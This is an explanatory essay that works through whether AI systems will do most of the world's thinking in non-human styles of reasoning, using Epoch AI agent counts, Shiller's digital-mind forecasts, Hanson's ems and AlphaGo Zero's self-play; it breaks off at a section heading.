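# Will most thinking be done by machines that reason differently from people?

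## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft plans and carry out research tasks, most of which only people could do ten years ago. Some writers expect these systems to do more of that work than all of humanity. Some expect them to reason in ways that people do not. Anyone who accepts both claims seems bound to accept that most of the world's thinking will follow procedures no person uses.

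"Thinking" here means cognitive work that produces something, such as a plan, a proof, a program or a decision, whether by a person or a machine. A style of reasoning is the procedure a system uses to get from a question to an answer. Even two people can reach the same answer by different styles. To find that 17 × 23 is 391, one might multiply 17 by 20 and add 51, while the other might notice that both numbers are three away from 20 and subtract 9 from 400.

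In steps, the argument runs:

1. Developers can copy an AI model cheaply and run many copies at once.
2. Enough copies will do most of the world's cognitive work.
3. Those copies reason in ways that people do not.
4. So most cognitive work will be non-human in style.

This argument seems to have no standard statement. Its parts come from a philosopher, a technology writer, an astronomer and a researcher on AI risk, among others, none of whom set out to make the whole argument. The steps also follow from one another less closely than a list of them suggests. Cheap copying makes it possible for machines to do most thinking, but doesn't make it likely, because the copies must also be good enough at the work and somebody must pay to run them. And machines could do most thinking while reasoning much as people do.

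### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

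Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the tokens in a very large amount of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper.

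Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Part of it is more imitation, now of good replies. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earned more reward. For example, the model might make dozens of attempts at a mathematics problem. A checker marks the final answers, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more probable. Much of each attempt is a chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises one account of the two stages, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate a range of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

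No one writes down how the model should reason at any stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Pretraining pushes a model towards the words people write, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that pass a check. Neither directly pushes it to produce those words or answers the way a person would. A network that predicts human text well may do so by reproducing human reasoning or by some other method that produces the same words, so we can't tell how it reasons just from the fact that it learned from people.

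The finished network is a file, and copying a file costs next to nothing. A running copy, working on its own task with its own context, is an instance. Instances do cost something to run, because each needs a share of some chips and their electricity, but none of them needs schooling. Training a surgeon yields one surgeon. A developer trains a model once, and every instance starts out with all of it. (The word "copy" is a little loose. One loaded network can serve many users at once, and Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, imagines a single model on one cluster of chips holding conversations on behalf of a hundred different virtual friends.)

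### A test in two fractions

Call the fraction of all cognitive work that machines do the machine share, *m*. Call the fraction of machine cognitive work that follows a style people do not use the non-human fraction, *d*. If *h* is the fraction of people's own work in such a style, the non-human share of everything is

$$m \times d + (1 - m) \times h$$

A non-human style is one that people do not use, so *h* is zero and the share is *m* × *d*. Most cognitive work will be non-human in style only if *m* × *d* exceeds 0.5.

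If machines do 80% of cognitive work, then *d*, the fraction of machine work that is non-human in style, must exceed 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, for the conclusion to be true. If machines do 60%, *d* must exceed 0.83. Since neither fraction can be larger than 1, both must be above a half. But machines could do most cognitive work, and most of that work could be non-human in style, and the conclusion could still be false. For example, if both fractions are 0.7, their product is 0.49.

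Growth in the number of machines strengthens the argument only up to a point. At *m* = 0.99 the threshold for *d* is 0.505, and further growth cannot bring it below 0.5. So even a forecaster who is certain of an overwhelming machine majority cannot tell whether the conclusion is true without some evidence about how the machines reason.

Calculating *d* requires sorting each piece of machine work into "human style" or "non-human style", but style is a matter of degree, so the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose each piece were scored from 0 to 1 for how far its procedure departs from anything people do, and that half of all machine work scored 0.4 and the other half 0.7. If work scoring above the cut-off counts as non-human, cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 give *d* values of 1, 0.5 and 0. With the same machines and *m* at 0.8, raising the cut-off would therefore change the non-human share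 of all thinking from 80% to 40% to zero.

How much this matters depends on whether styles of reasoning vary continuously or form clusters. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a graded capacity rather than a finite number of discrete kinds, and maps cells, brains, artificial agents and human–AI pairs by how they are organised. On its maps, the known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. If styles of reasoning also formed clusters, a cut-off placed in a gap would be fairly harmless. But the maps cover cognition in a very broad sense, including that of slime moulds, and on the map of systems without neurons only relative positions carry meaning. The maps can't be used to measure how far a language model is from a person.

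Whether a machine reasons differently from people also depends on the level of description. A computer multiplies in binary by shifting and adding. That is close to the long multiplication children learn at school, with two digits in place of ten, but it is also a sequence of steps that hardly anyone would ever carry out. Both descriptions are correct, so the same calculation counts as similar to human reasoning under the first and different from it under the second.

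The other fraction, *m*, is hard to measure because cognitive work has no agreed unit. Shiller considers two ways to count "digital minds", by which he means AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. One is to count individuals, which is difficult when owners can clone or fork them. The other is to count computations, which avoids having to tell individuals apart but requires a way to interpret the totals. He mostly counts individuals, and estimates that there will be possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. These figures are large relative to the human population, but they are not estimates of *m*, because a virtual friend that someone chats with for ten minutes a day counts as one individual while doing very little of the world's cognitive work.

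Counting raw operations errs in the opposite direction. Computers overtook people at arithmetic long ago, so if every sum were a unit of cognitive work, the argument's conclusion would have come true decades ago and attracted little attention. The argument is interesting only for work that people still regard as thinking a problem through. That category is vague, which makes estimates of *m* vague too.

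The two fractions may also move together. In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are sociable consumer products, such as companions, secretaries and game characters. Demand for them depends on how comfortable people are with person-like machines, so companies have a reason to make AI systems seem human. This bears on *d* only indirectly, because *d* concerns the procedure that produces the output, not how warm the output seems. Finally, *d* can fall without any change in the machines, because people can learn from them. If engineers pick up a method that an AI system found, it is no longer a style that people do not use.

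### Difference from humans and variety among AI systems

The product *m* × *d* does not depend on how many kinds of machine there are. Difference from humans is how far an AI system's style of reasoning departs from the styles people use, while variety among AI systems is how far AI systems, or instances of one system, differ from one another. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A billion identical minds that reasoned in an inhuman way would satisfy the argument, but a thousand AI systems with distinct styles would not if each style were one that some person uses.

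The word "alien" makes it easy to confuse the claim that machines reason differently from people with the claim that they reason differently from one another. Pierucci and colleagues separate a similar pair of questions about the representations inside language models, which are the patterns of numbers a network uses to encode an input. They ask whether independently trained models arrive at the same representations, and whether people can put those representations into human concepts. Two models could converge on an identical distinction for which no human has an adequate concept. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and do not claim to have found an example. A style of reasoning can also differ from ours and still be intelligible, as with binary multiplication, which is easy to understand even though people don't do it.

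Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known claim about variety. In an essay collected at Read the Sequences, he wrote that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. He reasoned that humans form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, while "AI" covers everything else. His claim is about possible designs, and the instances running at any one time are a much narrower group. Instances of one model share every number in the network and differ only in their contexts, so a forecast of a billion instances does not imply variety, and they could all miss the same thing if they share a blind spot.

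### Where the parts come from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that human thinking is one kind among many. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman gave it a lasting name in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He expected this space to have many discontinuities, and argued against both a single line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth continuum from the simplest mind to the cleverest. Shanahan explained in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that the phrase covers the biological minds on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy equates minds with software and gives a proof that there are infinitely many of them.

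That supports step 3 less than it may appear to, because developers start from human text or from tasks that people care about, rather than picking minds from the space at random. Either starting point could keep them in a small region of an infinite space.

In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2015) predicted that the most important thing about thinking machines is that "they will think different". He described human thinking as "only one species of thinking" and expected people to invent many more. Some scientific problems, he thought, might require hundreds of species of mind at once. His reason for the prediction is largely commercial, because a machine that thinks what people cannot is worth more than one that thinks what they already do. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) offers a milder version of the idea. It describes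 human intelligence as one planet among several, comparable with the others in many ways and distinct from them in many aspects.

Kelly's examples don't fit step 3 very well. He cites software that could pick any face out of about 3 billion and cars that would drive without getting distracted. These machines do more than people can, or do it without lapses, but a tireless clerk with an enormous filing cabinet would also fit that description while reasoning as people do. Pierucci and colleagues separate several things that writers mean by calling AI alien: capabilities beyond the human range, goals that diverge from human intentions, ideas people were unlikely to have, and concepts people cannot form. Step 3 requires an unfamiliar reasoning procedure, which is different from all four. An AI system could have one and still give ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

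Kelly also makes no estimate of how much of the world's thinking his artificial aliens would do. The astronomer Martin Rees (2015) makes the plainest claim about that share in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He argues that chemical and metabolic limits constrain the size and processing power of human-type brains but not of silicon, so on any definition of thinking the human contribution will be "utterly swamped by the cerebrations of AI". If he is right, *m* will end up close to 1. But Rees is considering the billions of years still ahead of the Earth, and *AI poses a threat on the scale of the pandemic* (Rees, 2023) repeats the claim and places it in the "far-distant future". An argument from physical limits cannot establish when this will happen. Others have offered dates, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose forecast concerns 2028.

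*AI*, an April 2026 post by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, seems to come closest to joining the parts of the argument. Grace (2026) describes two changes arriving together. The first is a glut of cognitive labour. Useful thinking used to come only from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to scale up, but people are now building factories to produce it. Population growth never caused a glut, because more people want more thinking as well as supplying it. The second change is the arrival of "new guys", Grace's term for agents that have their own goals, unlike tools that think only when someone uses them. She expects that developers will be able to create these agents trivially and that the agents' character will be unknown.

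Grace calls the new agents alien because nobody understands well how such a mind works, what its values are, or how far those values depart from human ones. This lack of understanding is compatible with any value of *d*, so it doesn't show that the agents reason differently from people. Her conclusion is a worry about who will control the new supply of thinking, and whether agents with the wrong values will end up holding most of it. That could happen even if the agents reasoned exactly as people do.

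### A machine majority that thinks as people do

Steps 1 and 2 could both be true while step 3 is false. The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of one particular human brain, with the same connections and patterns of signals, so it has the mental habits and styles of the person whose brain was scanned. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. In Hanson's scenario ems displace humans in most jobs, so *m* is high, perhaps 0.99, but *d* is close to zero, so *m* × *d* is too. Variety is also low. All the copies of one original form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, so copies of about a thousand human minds do most of the paid thinking.

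The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that ems would in practice differ only modestly from other AI, because whoever chose the originals would choose robot-like humans. He may be right about the choice, and a workforce copied from a few obsessive people would reason very differently from the average person. But it would still use styles of reasoning that some people use, so those styles count as human for the purposes of *d*, even though their range would be narrower.

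Kelly's objection is more basic, since he doubts that human-style thinking on silicon is practical at all. In a longer essay of 2017, he grants that any computer can in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. But real machines have limited time and memory, so he argues that the material a mind runs on shapes what it can do well. He concludes that complex minds on silicon will be "unhumanlike", and that anyone who builds with something closer to brain tissue will find it cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months. But ems are attractive because they can be copied. Hanson's employers pay for training once and spread the cost over a million copies, whereas each human needs some twenty years of upbringing after birth. Kelly's point about silicon is harder to dismiss. It depends on whether a machine can emulate a brain cheaply at useful speed, which Hanson assumes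 and Kelly denies. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the question remains open.

Hanson also assumed, based on the rate of progress in other kinds of AI, that they would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Instead, language models are already doing paid work while ems remain hypothetical. These models learned from what people wrote and contain no copy of anyone's brain, so Hanson's reason for expecting a human style of thinking does not apply to them.

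## Altman's forecast for 2028 and the count of AI workers

In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Outlook Business reported that he accepted his projections could be wrong but thought they "bear serious consideration". He also told the audience that AI would not unfold exactly as anyone predicts. Altman's company sells this capacity, so it makes sense to check his date against other people's figures.

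Altman's forecast is about capacity, whereas the machine share *m* is the fraction of cognitive work that machines actually do. Idle chips and sleeping people have capacity, but they do no work that counts in calculating *m*. Altman could therefore be right about 2028 while *m* is still well under a half, if the owners of the data centres have not found enough for the machines to do. He also named no unit in the reported remarks. "Intellectual capacity" could mean hours of thought, problems solved or raw computation, and these give very different dates.

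Elon Musk had made a similar-sounding claim at Davos a month earlier. *Live from Davos 2026*, the World Economic Forum's live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), recorded his prediction that by 2030 "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively". That prediction is about AI's ability, not its share of the world's thinking. An AI system could beat all of humanity on every hard problem and still do a tiny fraction of the world's thinking if it were expensive enough to run. A billion mediocre instances, on the other hand, could do most of the world's routine work without being smarter than anyone.

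### Seven million digital workers in 2025

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent "digital workers" a leading AI company could deploy on tasks AI could already do. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example, it divided the tokens the model produces in a day by the tokens a person gets through in a working day.

The group estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first started from press reports, which suggested that OpenAI was serving its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Chips serving models reach perhaps 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from ChatGPT's usage, which was probably around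 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Developers who had built GPT-5 into their own software added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. The group combined the two estimates and took 19 trillion as its median.

A person's daily tokens are harder to estimate, because people think far more than they say or write. The group assumed a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers. This assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, but GPT-5 may need many more tokens than a person to do the same task.

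Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens a finished task takes, using a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be enough for the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

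A "worker" in this estimate is a quantity of output, and no running copy of GPT-5 corresponds to one. The number also depends heavily on the decision to count tokens. Earlier writers had divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which the group puts at $10^{15}$ operations a second. The same chips then amount to only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer. (The post gives the gap as 500 times, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

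Even 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but it is less than 1% of the world's workforce. Epoch AI accepted that this would be too few to drive explosive economic growth, even if the AI could do everything a person can.

### Agents counted from chip memory

A year later the group counted something different. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as "one continuously running session" of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. This is close to an instance, and the definition does not refer to how much a person would have done in the same time.

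The calculation starts with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye estimated how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, the projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 would supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running on frontier models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper open model, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion.

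The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58. Someone who wants a large count can get one by picking a small model, but having more agents doesn't help if they can't do the job.

The number of agents a chip can serve also depends on how fast each one must run. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and hardware, runs a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many a system can keep going at once. Each session must meet a minimum speed and a maximum wait for the first token. According to NVIDIA, which reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips, the benchmark also simulates the pauses, with a median of one second, when an agent waits for other software. A "concurrent agent" in a test like this is a slot on a machine that produces tokens part of the time and waits for the rest. If customers demanded faster replies, each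 chip would serve fewer agents, although together those agents might get as much done.

The count also leaves out delays in building data centres, which Li and Bye mention, and software that doesn't use the hardware's full capacity. In related research, Epoch tested its model of chip performance on the language model Kimi K3 and got about half the predicted throughput from GB300s, according to a Russian-language report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

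### The comparison in hours

Hours are a rough measure of thinking, but they apply to both people and agents. A person with an ordinary office job works 40 hours a week, while an agent can run for all 168. Li and Bye therefore count each agent as 4.2 full-time employees, which makes their agents equivalent to between 140 million and 700 million full-time workers.

Suppose the world has a billion knowledge workers, who together work 40 billion hours a week. The world's 8.2 billion people are awake for about 900 billion hours a week. If every agent works nonstop and an hour of its time counts the same as a person's, the machine share is as follows.

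| Agents | Hours a week | *m*, if human work is 40 billion hours | *m*, if human work is 900 billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million on frontier models | 5.5 billion | 12% | 0.6% |
| 171 million on frontier models | 29 billion | 42% | 3% |
| 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 319 billion | 89% | 26% |

The figure of a billion knowledge workers is a fairly uncertain assumption. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million for the United States, out of 342 million people. At the same rate the whole world would have 2.4 billion, which is surely too many, since far more people elsewhere work on farms and in other manual jobs. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me, puts 6.8 million digital employees at 0.7%, presumably of a workforce of about a billion. 171 million agents would do 59% of the work if there were half a billion knowledge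 workers, and 23% if there were 2.4 billion.

Neither human total measures cognitive work very well. The forty billion hours leave out the farmer deciding when to plant and the parent planning a week of meals, but include many unproductive meetings. The nine hundred billion hours include time spent watching television. The time people spend on productive thinking must fall between the two totals, but nobody seems to have measured it.

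### Speed, idle time and waste

The table assumes that agents never stop and that they think at human speed. Neither is likely. For a better estimate, let *N* be the number of agents, *u* the fraction of the time they spend on useful tasks, *s* their speed relative to a person, and *r* the fraction of their effort that produces usable work, again relative to a person. The machines then supply

$$H = N \times 168 \times u \times s \times r$$

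human-equivalent hours a week. For *H* to match 40 billion hours, the product *u* × *s* × *r* must be 1.4 if there are 171 million agents and 7.2 if there are 33 million.

Speed could supply all of that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects about a million AI copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Counted by hours of work instead of by copies, they equal 50 million agents at human speed, which is within Epoch's range. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after artificial general intelligence, and later a speed of ten times a person's or more. *Counting AGIs* quotes his figure among several others and describes various ways to make such counts. If his 100 million worked nonstop at ten times human speed, they would do 81% of the hours of work in a world with a billion knowledge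 workers.

But speed varies a great deal with the task. 01.me multiplies its count of digital employees by 10 to 100 for writing code and documents, but gives them no speed advantage at operating desktop software, where they must click through menus and wait for windows to open. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the best agent it cites succeeded on 72.7% of tasks and people on 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. If each step takes an agent as long as it takes a person, *s* is 1 and *r* is between 0.37 and 0.71. Agents that succeed about as often as people can therefore do much less work per hour.

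Idle time could matter more than either. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models and the rest to train them and do experiments. The companies with the best models also don't own most of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of a world total of 16 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A calculation that assumes a frontier agent in every available slot therefore gives a maximum.

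Projected revenue is another check on how busy the agents would be. Li and Bye project that if leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But running paid work on only a fifth of the hardware at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. At those prices, $1 trillion would cover paid work on just 4% to 8% of the hardware.

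That is probably too pessimistic, because prices are falling. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the same trillion dollars would buy much more thinking by the end of 2027. Developers also run agents for their own research, which brings in no revenue directly. Still, there has to be demand for the work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes future demand for tokens as tough to estimate, because it depends on what AI will be able to do and how fast people adopt it. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or there will be a glut of agents.

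Much of what agents process is also repetition. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, the seven-day average in August 2026 was 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people using the models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored text they were rereading. Without those tokens, the agents' average is at most 1.1 trillion, which is less than the figure for people, although that figure probably includes some rereading too. Rereading affects token counts much more than hours, because an hour spent on a task counts as one hour however much the agent rereads.

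Small changes in these assumptions can together change *m* a lot. Suppose 100 million agents work at five times human speed, and half of their effort produces usable work. If they are busy 10% of the time, they do the equivalent of 4.2 billion human hours of usable work a week, and *m* is about 10% when they are compared with a billion knowledge workers. If they are busy half of the time, *m* is 34%. If they work at ten times human speed, are busy 80% of the time, and 70% of their effort is usable, *m* is 70%. Even then, most thinking would be non-human in style only if *d* were above 0.71.

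Epoch's hardware count stops at the end of 2027, a year before Altman's date. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. One more year at that rate would bring the number of frontier agents to between 109 million and 564 million. Working nonstop at human speed, they could supply 18 billion to 95 billion hours a week. Knowledge workers' 40 billion paid hours fall well within that range, so Altman's forecast is plausible if that is what he means by the capacity outside data centres. If he means everything that people could think about while awake, frontier agents would need to be 10 to 50 times as fast as a person.

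### Workers who can do only some of the job

GPT-5 could do some parts of many jobs but all of very few, so it could replace few workers, even though the term "worker equivalent" suggests a replacement. An AI system that writes a thousand contracts in an hour but can't tell which of them the client needs can't replace a thousand lawyers.

Epoch AI accepts this, and says it would be wrong to conclude that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs. But it argues that the count will become more meaningful over time, because the range of tasks AI can do keeps widening. It expects the count to become a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do things that no person could. Employers have a financial reason to adopt AI quickly wherever it can do the work. An hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer, and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

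This seems right about economic impact, but the objection is stronger for *m*. Suppose that AI can do 30% of the 40 billion hours of knowledge work, and that data centres have ten times the capacity they need for it. Employers hand over those 12 billion hours and people carry on with the other 28 billion, so *m* is 30%. The spare capacity makes no difference unless someone finds a use for it. To reach a majority, machines would have to do more than 16 billion hours of work that nobody was doing before. If the people who lost tasks took up new ones and again worked 40 billion hours in total, that figure would rise to 28 billion.

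There might well be work for these AI workers. As thinking gets cheaper, people find new uses for it. A company that could never afford to have someone read every customer complaint, for example, might set an agent to do it. There is also some evidence that AI is replacing human work. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults in the United States by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The share of work that moved to AI could be much smaller than this share of workers.

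Adding workers also stops helping at some point. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even with millions of automated researchers, progress might depend on how well anyone could divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A million agents on one problem would put in a million hours every hour, so *m* would be high if measured in hours. But many of them might repeat one another's work, and together they might achieve little more than a thousand agents could.

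### Digital minds up to 2050

Shiller counts individuals, and his forecast for 2050 starts from what people might want AI for. To qualify as a digital mind, a system needs several of 5 traits, which are lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to act in an environment and to learn and grow. A program that answered every question very well but had no goals or personality would hardly count. His numbers therefore leave out some machine thinking that belongs in *m*.

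To estimate demand, he goes through possible uses one at a time, from therapists to robot pets, and multiplies the number of potential customers by the share he guesses will adopt the product. To estimate supply, he projects the growth of AI chips, sets aside 0.01% of their capacity for digital minds in his moderate scenario and 0.1% in his optimistic one, and divides that by the capacity one mind would need. He bases the size of a mind on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023.

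Shiller's median demand estimate rises from about 5 million digital minds in 2030 to hundreds of millions in the 2040s. His moderate supply scenario starts at 44 million and reaches around 2 billion by the later 2040s. His 97.5th percentile for demand rises from 2.3 billion in 2030 to 91 billion in 2050, and his optimistic supply scenario ends at 284 billion.

He concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, which fits his totals, since they require only one chip in ten thousand, or one in a thousand. The limit is how many digital minds people have a use for, so better chips alone would not raise the number, just as they wouldn't fill Epoch's agent slots.

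The sociable consumer products that dominate his median case need not run for long. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, because people don't spend much longer than that with their friends. A billion of them would supply 6 billion hours a week, about as many as 36 million agents working around the clock. It isn't clear how much of this would count as cognitive work, since a long chat about someone's bad day may not produce anything else.

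The number of companions people want also depends on the number of people. The number of digital workers has no such limit, and a company might employ a million digital researchers if they paid for themselves. So the kinds of digital minds that contribute most to Shiller's average, which a few scenarios with enormous numbers pull up, differ from those that contribute most to his median. Replacements for office workers and participants in simulations contribute most to the average. When he weights each digital mind by its hours of activity and by how many of the listed traits it has, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median, while employees and researchers dominate the average.

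The mix of digital minds affects how they reason as well as how many there are. If most are companions built to seem human, *m* will probably be low. A high *m* requires enormous numbers of digital workers, whose employers want correct answers and may not care whether a person would reach them the same way. So an average over all digital minds could make machines seem to reason more like people than the digital workers do.

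But this is only a tendency, since a worker might reason like a person and a charming companion might not. Shiller sees no obvious reason for AI to have a cognitive form like ours. He can imagine a future like Hanson's, in which AI workers have minds much like people's, and another in which specialised tools with no personality do most of the labour under a few AI overseers. Public feeling could also push either way. If customers came to dislike person-like machines, companies might make them look more mechanical without changing how they reason.

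Experts have also made forecasts about digital minds, but in terms of welfare capacity, which means roughly how well or badly a being's life can go. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked experts how many years after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. A mind could have a large welfare capacity and do no work, so the experts' answers can't be converted into estimates of *m*.

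### How the unit sets the date

A machine majority comes soonest if thinking is counted in tokens. At 240,000 tokens a day each, a billion knowledge workers produce 240 trillion a day, about 13 times GPT-5's estimated daily output in 2025. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If OpenAI's output kept growing at that rate, it would pass that of the knowledge workers by the middle of 2027, and by 2029 it would pass that of everyone on Earth thinking for 16 hours a day. Epoch expects growth to slow, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* also reports, but even with a delay of a year or two, the date would still be soon. This count treats every token as equal to a token of human thought, but on METR's tasks GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as human thought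 would.

Machines could be doing most of the thinking around 2028 if only hours of knowledge work count, provided that the agents are fast, busy and able to do most of the tasks. If all waking hours count, reaching a majority would take several more years of growth at the current rate, unless agents were much faster than people or cheap models counted as equals.

Counting brain-equivalents gives a later date. If OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents match about 100,000 brains, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 matched 3 or 4 million brains. The human population is about 2,000 times larger. If computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, it would close that gap around 2032, but estimates of what a brain computes are so uncertain that the date could be years earlier or later.

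Weighting thinking by price could delay a machine majority indefinitely. At the debugging prices above, 5 to 100 hours of machine work count as much as one hour of an engineer's. As AI gets cheaper, each machine hour counts for less, so machines' share by price could shrink even as they do more of the work.

For finished work, *m* has a clear value only where a person could have done the same job, because otherwise there is no way to say how many human hours the work was worth. Many uses of cheap AI have no human equivalent. Suppose an agent reads ten thousand scientific papers to write a one-page plan. A person would have read twenty and written a page nearly as good. The agent has done a few days of human work if one counts the page, or several years if one counts the reading.

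## Go and chess programs that learned without human games

We can't determine *d*, the non-human fraction of machines' work, by counting the machines. Board games are a good place to start looking for evidence about it, because researchers have trained very strong programs to play them without any human examples. Such a program can't have copied its style from people.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind trained its successor, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described superhuman performance "with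 no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research.

### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every possible move and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless before training.

A search improves on the network's suggestions. Before each move in training, the program explores 1,600 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the running average for each move that led there. The search therefore visits better moves more often. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the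 positions after A keep turning out badly. If the search makes 400 of its 1,600 visits to A and 1,000 to B, it recommends A with a probability of 25% and B with 62.5%.

The program plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's recommendations and the actual result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to minimise

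$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here *z* is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, **p**, match the search's, **π**. The third penalises large parameters, θ. In the example, training would make the network favour B. The next search would start from better suggestions and find even better moves, which would become the network's next target.

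People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the scoring and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, but no guidance on what makes a good move. AlphaZero, a more general version, doesn't use the symmetry. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game. After four hours of training, it was better at chess than Stockfish, a champion program built on human knowledge, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

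### A network trained on people and a network trained on itself

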